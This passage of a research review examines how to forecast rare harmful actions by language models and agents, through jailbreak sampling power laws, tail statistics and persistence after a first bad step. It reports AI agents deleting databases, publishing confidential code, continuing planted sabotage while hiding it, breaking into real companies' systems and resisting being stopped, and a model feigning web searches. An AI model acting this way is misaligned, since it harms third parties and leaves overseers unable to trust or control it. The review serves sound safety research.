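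To test forecasts of misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many system prompts, standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions. One option in each question involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying important data, such as the model's weights, elsewhere. The Gumbel-tail method was again much better than the log-normal method at forecasting how often a system prompt would make the model favour the misaligned option. It had a smaller advantage at forecasting the worst prompt when no prompt in the test had made that option the likelier one, with an average error of 14 percentage points against 18 for the log-normal method.

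These results are good evidence against forecasting rare risks from a curve fitted to typical queries, but weaker evidence that the Gumbel-tail line would work for a real deployment. The models are several generations old, and most of the experiments on dangerous substances used the probability of one fixed answer or key word as a proxy for harm. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, though, and its forecasts were also fairly accurate. No forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion in deployment is a millionfold increase. The test and deployment queries also always came from the same source, so no new kind of query could appear after release.

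### When the riskiest inputs are of a different kind

In Anthropic's summary, Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and shallow readings would not reveal it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the Gumbel-tail line. The tail must stay nearly straight out to the scale of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of input that will prove riskiest. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If nothing in the test resembles them, the line describes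 only the other prompts.

The forecasts also failed on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labelled toxic from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and computed the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the result was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a forecast can fail badly even when the deployment is less than ten times the size of the test.

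Angell and colleagues had more success with extreme value theory. They took 309 requests, each worded 25 ways, and split the resulting 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% for a simulated deployment. Risk estimates from the evaluation set reliably approximated the chance that the deployment would contain a query above a given level of risk. This was a fairly easy test, because the deployment set was only a little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and the two may well have contained different wordings of the same requests.

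Better statistical methods can't predict a model's behaviour on rare inputs if its behaviour on common ones is little guide to it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change how the model is trained. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment risk from the test, and penalise the model for errors in the forecast. A model could reduce this penalty by becoming riskier on inputs where the forecast was too high, so they block any training signal that would raise an input's risk.

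They tried this on a game in which a model has to keep a password secret and a few rare prompts are very good at extracting it. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when they trained the model only to be less risky. Most of the experiments used very small models, and a training method that works on a password game may not work on an agent with access to a server. Still, the experiments show that training can change how well a model's behaviour on common inputs predicts its behaviour on rare ones, so a forecast that was accurate for one model may be inaccurate for its successor.

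### Do fitted preferences carry over?

The example of logistic and normal noise assumed that an agent becomes less likely to choose an option as the option gets worse. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this assumption using outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues. They turned each outcome into a ladder of seven statements that differed in one property, with the original in the middle, three less desirable versions below it and three more desirable ones above. For instance, a ladder might vary the quality of a generator but not the number of generators. They kept 100 ladders after screening out faulty ones. They then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, twenty times each, in 16 model configurations.

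If a model's preferences are coherent, its chance of choosing the ladder's statement over a given fixed statement should never fall as the ladder's statement becomes more desirable. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves met this condition. The share ranged from 10.1% for a base model with no chat training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when Ajayi and colleagues compared two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the more desirable one 97% of the time.

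A simple logistic model still predicted the choices well. Given two held-out trials, one in which a language model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, the fit assigned the higher probability to the first about 92% of the time. With the steps shuffled at random, the figure would have been about 66%. A fit can therefore predict most choices and still be wrong about what happens when an option gets slightly better or worse. Estimating the probability of a rare choice depends on predicting the effects of many such changes correctly.

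The 59.5% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because one small dip anywhere in a curve counts as a failure. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps up, a chance of about 8% per step would produce the same figure. Some neighbouring steps may also have been too similar to tell apart, but random sampling can't explain most of the reversals, because the researchers set the temperature to zero. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, which may have helped it get the top score.

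Ajayi and colleagues also argue that the reversals aren't just imprecision, since they were more common for religion and personal freedom than for life and species. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion, three personal freedom, and four life and species.

Preferences also depend on what the model is doing when it expresses them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between 50 outcomes in five contexts. One context was neutral, and in the other four the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They asked about every pair twenty times in each context and fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each set of answers.

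Models ranked outcomes in a similar order across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the rates at which models traded one outcome for another also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none when writing a news article.

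Some of this may be noise, since the highest of five estimates always exceeds the lowest, and a ratio becomes unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to determine whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted to read. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting rare behaviour, because the agent's choices change either way.

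Shifts of this size would greatly change how often rare choices occur. An exchange rate is a ratio of utilities, not a gap between them, but suppose a gap grew by the same factor of 2.47. A choice the agent made 1% of the time would then occur one time in 85,000 under logistic noise, and about one time in 220 million under normal noise. A utility function measured in one context could therefore predict common choices in another fairly well and still be useless for estimating rare ones.

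Such shifts may occur because a model has several preference rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fitted mixtures of internally consistent rankings to models' choices, and these often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking with noise. If a ranking with a small weight put a bad option first, it would act as a hidden second goal.

### From choices to conduct

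In all of these tests, a model chooses between descriptions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined whether preferences expressed this way affect how well models work. They fitted utilities for seven models over religions, animal species, countries and policies, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts, for what the prompt described as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

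Offering models a prize they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Judges who didn't know which prize a model had been offered favoured the work done for the preferred prize 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, because directly telling them to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

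Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of preferences that motivate behaviour elsewhere. Their results support this for effort on writing tasks, but an agent that deletes a database is choosing what to do, not how hard to try. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. However, when success would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated prize. So some values can influence how a model works, even if the finer distinctions in a fitted ranking don't.

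In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard tests of economic and social preferences and had them play three games in which players' own interests conflict with the group's. Preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. The researchers also fitted a utility function to the play in one game, along with parameters for short-sighted planning, noise, repeating the last move and occasional lapses. The fit retained some predictive value in the other games. Utilities inferred from behaviour may therefore carry over better than those inferred from tests, at least for ordinary moves in similar games.

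### Where to look for rare acts

Someone who models the typical run could argue that a utility function may show which kinds of rare act to look for, even though it won't give their rates. Logistic and normal noise give very different probabilities that an agent will choose an option 2d or 3d below the best one, but under both, the option at 2d is more likely than the one at 3d. If an agent puts a high value on finishing its task and a low value on other people's property, testers should concentrate on situations in which it can finish only by overstepping its permission. They could then measure the probability of the harmful act in those situations directly, perhaps with importance sampling, which makes rare outputs more common in a test and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

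The evidence better supports this modest claim. Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad order of outcomes was stable across contexts, and Ajayi and colleagues found that models' choices mostly moved in the right direction along a ladder. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns. Choosing which situations to test requires only a rough ranking, and a mistake in it wastes some effort, whereas a mistaken rate could lead a developer to release a dangerous agent.

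Even the ranking of options by mean utility can mislead if some options are noisier than others. In a Thurstonian model, an agent picks an option in about 3 of every 100,000 runs if its mean utility is 4 below the best option's and the difference between the two draws has a standard deviation of 1. If a worse option is 6 below the best but the standard deviation is 2, the agent picks it in about 130 of every 100,000 runs, roughly forty times as often. Analysts can fit a separate variance for each outcome, but they have to estimate it from common choices, which may not predict rare ones.

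In the GPT-5.6 incidents, knowing that the agent was overeager to finish would have given testers a good reason to try jobs like the one with the missing virtual machines, but no reason to test for the mishandled variable that wiped home directories. Testers who use a utility function to decide what to test would therefore still need to run many tasks that the function gives them no reason to choose.

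## How repetition and wording change the risk

After choosing their tasks, testers must decide how many times to run each one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) says that safety benchmarks typically give a model each prompt only once. How much risk this misses depends on how the risk is spread across the prompts.

Suppose two models each face 1,000 harmful requests. Model A has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each request. Model B always gives harmful answers to the same ten requests and never to the other 990. With one answer per request, both models give about ten harmful answers, so their results look alike. With a hundred answers per request, model A gives at least one harmful answer to about 634 of the requests, and model B to only ten. One run per input is therefore a fair way to estimate the average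 per-query risk, if there are enough inputs and they resemble real ones, but it reveals almost nothing about how many of those inputs would produce a harmful answer if repeated enough times.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models, the gap between one answer and many was large for every model:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
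|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, because the samples were taken at temperature 1. But the number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as samples accumulated, which a change in temperature alone would not cause.

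More samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests with larger samples. A harmful output usually appears in n samples only if its probability is above roughly 1/n. Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems to have more requests with a risk above one in a thousand, and Llama-3.1-8B more with a risk somewhat below that. Someone choosing between them would need to know how often the same request is likely to come up.

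The automated judge's mistakes accumulate too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate, about one in 50,000 even if every harmful answer the judge found for that model was a false alarm. At that rate, about 68% of the requests would still have drawn a truly harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, instead of 74%. The judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, but its error rate for Llama-3.1-8B would have to be nearly seven times as high as one in 50,000 for false alarms to explain that model's whole result.

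### Rewording the request

For their forecasting test, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 wordings of each request, with instructions only to paraphrase. Using importance sampling, they found that these rewordings changed the per-query risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the risk rose from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

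Those figures are for the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, so they show how far wording can move the risk, not its usual effect. The highest of 25 estimates is also likely to be an overestimate. To check, the team took 100 of the requests and sampled 100 answers to the original wording and to the riskiest rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is clearly real, but some rewordings also made the request milder, and a model that answers a milder request more readily may be behaving sensibly. One rewording, about disputing a credit card charge, left out the user's admission that they wanted to trick the shop.

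Because of this sensitivity, it is unsafe to estimate total risk by multiplying the risk of one wording by the number of people who will ask. For example, the request with the 19% rewording has 26 wordings. If users were equally likely to choose any of them, and the other 25 each carried a risk of one in a million, the average risk for Phi-4 would be about 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the risk of the original wording. A tester who sampled 20 answers to each wording, or 520 in total, would have a 98.5% chance of seeing a harmful one, but would almost certainly see none in 520 answers to the original wording alone.

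### Seeds and temperature

A model can respond differently to the same request, even with identical wording. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so each new seed gives a new draw. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A request "flipped" at a given temperature if its five answers did not all get the same label.

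| Model | Requests that flipped at temperature 0 | Requests that flipped at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

Tiny rounding differences in a graphics chip's arithmetic can change which token ranks highest, so answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where in principle they should not. At this setting, all five answers were identical, character for character, for 73.4% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B but for only 17.6% of those to Qwen 2.5 7B.

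The judge caused some of the flips by labelling identical answers differently. Among requests where all five answers were identical, it gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5 7B's 81 flips at temperature 0. Larsen treats this as a lower bound because it covers only the requests with identical answers. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it caused about 51 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 7B and one or two of the roughly 45 for Llama 3.1 8B.

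Larsen also had a second judge label the answers from these two models. Keeping only the answers that both judges labelled alike reduced the flip rate across all temperatures from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as an estimate of judge error, since the filter also removes answers that really are borderline.

Many flips are not very alarming. A change from refusal to partial help counts as a flip, and requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than any other kind. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label for 89% of the copyright requests, 22% of the hacking requests and none of the self-harm requests.

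A higher temperature made the answers less consistent, but not clearly more harmful on average. In Larsen's study, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to help anyone. Broadwater sampled each prompt 100 times and found that the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.

Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, because for Llama 3.1 8B the majority label among three answers matched the majority among all 20 about 95% of the time. This is reasonable advice for identifying the typical run, but it helps very little in detecting rare behaviours. A majority vote discards unusual answers, and a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time will be absent from all three samples 97% of the time.

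### Why success follows a power law

In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues tested repeated attempts at harmful requests, a method known as best-of-n jailbreaking, and found that the share leading models eventually answered rose along a predictable curve as the number of attempts grew. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the curve's counterintuitive shape.

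For a single input with per-query risk p, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small, so it falls exponentially with n. If 100 attempts leave a 40% chance of no success, 1,000 attempts leave 0.4^10, or about 0.01%. Averaged over many inputs, however, the chance of no success fell much more slowly, as a power of n.

The reason is that inputs differ in risk. Let f(p) be the density of inputs with risk p. The share of inputs that still have no success after n attempts is

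S(n) = ∫ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

When n is large, almost every input with a risk well above 1/n has already produced a success, so only the inputs with risks close to zero matter. Suppose the density there is about C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Then

S(n) ≈ C ∫ e^(−np) p^(b−1) dp, with p running from 0 to infinity

Extending the range to infinity adds almost nothing, because the exponential is tiny there. Substituting t = np moves n outside the integral:

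S(n) ≈ C·n^(−b) ∫ e^(−t) t^(b−1) dt = C·Γ(b)·n^(−b)

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which is constant for a given b. When b is smaller, more of the inputs have a risk close to zero, and the share falls more slowly. With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the share, since 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5. The table compares this with a case in which every input has the same risk. Both cases start from a 40% share after 100 attempts.

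| Attempts per input | Inputs with no success, b = 0.3 | Inputs with no success, same risk for all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10% | practically none |
| 100,000 | 5% | practically none |

The riskiest inputs produce a success early, so the ones that remain are safer and safer. If n attempts on an input have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is about b/n. With b = 0.3, that is 0.3% after 100 failures and 0.03% after 1,000.

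Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against Hughes and colleagues' data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and for most models the average over requests followed a power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law can arise only if the density of inputs with success rates near zero has the form the explanation assumes. The same pattern appeared when small language models made repeated attempts at maths problems, so it is not specific to harmful requests.

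Llama 3 8B Instruct did not follow the pattern, because it gave a harmful answer to every request within the permitted number of attempts. It had no cluster of requests with risks near zero, and the share of requests still without a harmful answer fell faster than any power law. A judge that wrongly marked answers as harmful at a constant rate would eventually have the same effect, since every request would have at least a small chance of an apparent success.

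Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived the same power law by assuming that per-query risks follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate b from a small number of attempts, n, and extrapolate to a larger number, N:

S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^b

In their tests, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts gave an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with repetition. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the 15th attempt.

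This accuracy is impressive, but it covers only a tenfold extrapolation. If some inputs carried no risk, the share without a success would eventually level off instead of halving with every tenfold increase in attempts. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish those inputs from ones with a risk of one in a million. The fitted b also comes from one set of requests and one way of asking, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change if either changes.

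### Ordinary and persistent use

Most people ask a question once and take the answer they get, so the risk from ordinary use is the average per-query risk over the inputs people send. A persistent user who wants a harmful answer repeats a query until one appears, so the risk then depends on how many inputs would produce a harmful answer within the attempts that user can make. The same policy can therefore be fairly safe in ordinary use and unsafe against persistent users.

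Suppose the risk of a harmful answer is 1% per attempt for one request in ten and one in a million for the rest. If 1,000 people each ask once, about one of them gets a harmful answer. If 1,000 people each repeat their request up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first harmful answer, about 101 of them get one. But the second group receives about 910,000 answers in total, so its rate of harmful answers is 0.011%, compared with 0.1% for the first group. A company that tracked only the rate per answer would conclude that the persistent users were the safer group.

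Broadwater argues that sampling each prompt only one to three times understates the risk of repeated use. This is true of the chance of at least one failure, but not of the average failure rate, which can be estimated without bias from a single answer to each of many prompts.

Larsen collected 20 answers for each of 3,504 combinations of request and model, and found at least one fully compliant answer for 454 of them. For half of these 454, a user repeating the request would need about two attempts or fewer on average to get a fully compliant answer. Twenty answers can reveal only the easier cases, and some of the 454 probably involved requests for copyrighted text.

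Limiting the number of attempts helps only modestly. With b = 0.3, as in the table, cutting a persistent user's attempts from 1,000 to 100 lowers the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer from 80% to 60%. Anyone who downloads an open model can make as many attempts as their computer allows.

Drawing one response per input is the right way to forecast ordinary use. Williams and colleagues did this for each conversation, and their forecasts for OpenAI's models were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Drawing more responses per conversation would not have fixed this, because the error seems to have come mainly from differences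 between the simulation and the real system.

The two kinds of use are harder to tell apart with agents. Nobody wants the log-clearing agent to delete the database, but a scheduled job may give it the same input a million times, and each run is another chance for that to happen. A developer may also rerun a coding agent until its work passes the tests, and end up keeping the one run in which the agent cheated.

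### Do the results carry over to frontier agents?

Angell and colleagues tested small open models on single requests, without extended reasoning or tools, and a judge scored the text. A company with a frontier agent could reasonably question whether the results apply to its product.

The doubt about judged text is partly justified. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2-7B answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times at temperature 0.8, without changing the wording. With one answer per request, none of their three automated methods found a harmful answer. With 100 answers per request, a method that only checked for stock refusal phrases counted a success on every request, a trained classifier counted one on 80% of requests, and a model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted one on 50%. Some of the apparent successes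 were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

One of the researchers put the figure at about 42% after an informal reading. The choice of judge can therefore more than double the apparent risk, but the rise from none to around 40% or 50% is hard to dismiss. The judge that Angell and colleagues used is closer to the strictest of the three, since it scores how much an answer would help someone with a harmful aim. Nguyen and colleagues also limited sampling to at most the 40 most likely tokens at each step, but harmful answers still appeared.

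Frontier models behave better than open-weight ones, but the difference in single runs is not enormous. *AURA-Eval* (2026) found that, on tasks agents could complete safely, frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases and open-weight models in 12.0% to 21.5%. When the task had no safe solution and the agent needed to stop or step in, even the frontier models acted unsafely in 26.8% to 40.0% of cases. These rates come from difficult test cases and don't show how the gap would change with repetition.

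*HarmProfile* (2026) contains more than 80,000 validated harmful text outputs from 23 frontier models. These outputs were collected deliberately, so the total proves that the tail exists but does not measure its probability. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists real cases in which agents knowingly exceeded their instructions or hid what they had done, including 25 that involved both. It cannot be used to calculate a rate either, because there is no count of the runs that went well.

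The best evidence on repeated runs of agents comes from *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built simulated workplaces with files, payments and permissions, and judged agents on what they did as well as what they wrote. They ran each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times and counted a failure if any run ended in an action that broke the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3% of combinations in one run and 11% within ten runs. The much older GPT-4o failed on 23% and 51%.

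If every combination had carried the same risk, ten runs would have raised these figures to about 26% and 93%. The actual rise was much smaller, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in some combinations, as it is with harmful requests. The safer model's failures still rose more in relative terms, nearly quadrupling while GPT-4o's roughly doubled.

The general pattern seems to carry over to agents, but the rates measured on small models don't. A simulated user often pushed the agent towards a violation and adapted to its replies, so repeated runs could differ in wording as well as in the agent's random sampling. The results therefore describe persistent attackers better than ordinary work. Ten runs are also too few to show whether the combinations that GPT-5.6 Sol handled safely would fail once in a hundred runs or once in a billion.

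## Can rare actions add up to a catastrophe?

A failure that occurs once in a thousand runs may be tolerable if it does little damage and leads to nothing else. People who favour modelling the typical run think isolated failures are nearly always this limited, because the most serious harms require an agent to take several steps towards a goal. Whether they are right depends largely on what an agent does after its first bad step.

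### The probability of five steps

Take again the data theft that needs five harmful steps, and suppose that the agent takes the first by accident with probability p = 10^-3. Let r be the probability that an agent that has just taken one of the steps goes on to take the next. This is a simple measure of *persistence*, the degree to which one rare action makes further actions of the same kind likely. The probability of the whole theft is

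P = p × r^4

If the steps are independent, r is also 10^-3 and P is 10^-15. If the first step makes the rest nearly certain, r is close to 1 and P is about 10^-3.

| Persistence r | Probability of all five steps | Expected thefts in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10^-15 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.1 | 10^-7 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 × 10^-5 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 × 10^-4 | 656 |
| 1 | 10^-3 | 1,000 |

Raising r from 0.001 to 0.5 makes the theft about 60 billion times as likely, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 makes it only 16 times as likely. An analyst therefore needs to know whether r is small, but not its precise value. If r is above 0.5, a rare slip is nearly as dangerous as a rare hidden goal.

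Independent accidents can also add up to a catastrophe if their effects last. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, which can happen in any order and in different runs, and the agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking each step at each opportunity. Each step has a lasting effect, such as an alarm that stays off. After 1,000 opportunities for each step, the agent has taken any given one with probability 63%, and all five with probability 0.63^5, or about 10%. After 5,000 opportunities for each, the probability that it has taken all five is 97%. But if someone fixes each fault within about ten opportunities, each is present only about 1% of the time, and the probability that all five are present at once is about 10^-10.

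In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepts that many small misaligned actions could add up to a catastrophe, but mainly if the model is misaligned across a wide range of inputs. With narrower misalignment, Anthropic thinks this could happen only if the first bad action gave the model significant control over what it read later, or if the same trigger reliably appeared in many similar situations. Recent incidents provide some evidence about both possibilities.

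### One action that does all the damage

When one action is enough to cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter whether the agent persists. If a single command destroys the database, the probability of disaster is p, the probability that the agent runs that command, whatever goals it usually pursues. This is the clearest case for putting an upper bound on the probability of rare actions.

The deletions by GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were of this kind. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes two more such incidents, both with early versions of the model. In one, the model published confidential code against the user's wishes. In the other, a user asked it to end one evaluation, and it shut down every user's evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic acknowledges that monitors that review actions afterwards are unsuitable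 for irreversible harm, so protection has to come from the model itself or from controls that block the action.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme case of Mythos Preview's recklessness could leave a permanent security hole or set up a copy of the model outside Anthropic's monitoring. The worst damage would still come later, when something exploited the hole or the copy misbehaved. The premise that harm needs several steps is therefore more plausible for the worst outcomes than for merely expensive ones.

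To measure how often models take destructive actions, Anthropic gave them difficult tasks in simulated production systems, with time pressure and no human to ask. Mythos Preview did something destructive 0.3% of the time. Another test used real internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut each session off just before that point and had the model being tested take the next action. Mythos Preview's action was destructive in 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6's in 40% to 48%, by hugobowne's reading of the chart.

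The rates in the coding sessions were below 50%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that such behaviour is abnormal, but they were far above the 0.3% in the other test. The two tests used different tasks, and Anthropic chose the coding sessions because a model had misbehaved in them, so the higher rates don't apply to ordinary work. They do suggest that destructive actions happen mostly in particular situations where they are quite likely, much as harmful answers come mostly from certain requests.

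### One action that redirects the rest of the run

An agent reads its own earlier output before each new action, so a bad action becomes part of the input to its next decision. Researchers can directly measure whether bad behaviour persists by stopping a run just after a bad action, restarting it many times from that point and counting how often the agent continues to behave badly. Few such measurements exist, and their results vary widely.

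Before Mythos Preview's release, outside testers gave Claude models partly finished AI research tasks that already contained small acts of sabotage. Anthropic reports that an early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. The testers saw no sabotage by Mythos Preview when they hadn't planted any.

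Persistence in this test was therefore low but not zero. The implication for a longer plan depends on whether 7% is the chance of taking each further step or of finishing the whole plan. If it applies to each step, a five-step plan that begins once in a thousand runs has a 2.4 × 10^-8 probability of being completed. If a model that carries on always finishes, the probability is 7 × 10^-5. Mythos Preview was also more inclined than Opus 4.6 to hide what it was doing. When it carried on, its reasoning and output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The testers warn that models may have recognised the tests, and that it isn't clear whether models would ever start such sabotage in real use.

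Persistence was much higher in the real break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed study of the three it had already disclosed. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and had wrongly been told it had no internet access. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and then got into a security company's live database. An internal research model broke into another outside company's system. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the target's, downloaded user records and deleted some.

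Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions, sometimes adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. Without the reminder, the model didn't stop in any of the replays. With it, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. Replays with three turns of harmless work after the reminder would help show how much of the drop was due to momentum and how much to instructions ordinarily losing influence over later turns.

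The research model's run ended fairly well, because the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. Anthropic then replayed that moment for up to ten actions at a time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, so the rare event in this run was the decision to stop. If every further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all such runs would stop within about 120 actions, and only 6% would still be going after 500. If the decisions were strongly correlated, a model that didn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

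The two sets of results probably differ partly because breaking into systems was the assigned task in the cybersecurity exercises, whereas the sabotage worked against the research. The model's beliefs also mattered. Every replay stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into the research model's reasoning that the target was real, but none stopped when the statement was that the internet was simulated. When the instructions allowed the model to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its original target had gone down.

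Persistence therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the bad action serves the agent's existing goal. This supports modelling the typical run, because the ordinary aim of finishing the task explains most of what happened in the break-ins. But an analyst could not have predicted from that aim how hard the models would be to stop. Predicting that requires modelling how the probabilities of later actions change after the first bad one, which supports modelling the variation. A tail bound can also cover these runs, provided it applies to whole runs and is not calculated by multiplying the probabilities of single actions as if they were independent.

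More measurements would help, but researchers first need runs that contain the rare action. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples of behaviours that a small model shows at rates from one in ten responses to one in 100,000. No method was both efficient and faithful to how the behaviour occurs naturally. Planting the bad action by hand, as the outside testers did, is efficient, but a model may treat a planted action differently from one it would have taken itself.

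### One action that spreads to other agents

Agents that share files or messages can pass bad behaviour on. Suppose each misbehaving agent leads R others, on average, to misbehave. If R is below 1, a single lapse produces an average of 1/(1 − R) misbehaving agents in total, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the behaviour can keep spreading until too few unaffected agents remain to sustain it. With an R of 1.5, about 58% of single lapses would spread this way, if the number of agents each one influences follows a Poisson distribution.

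The best-known example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

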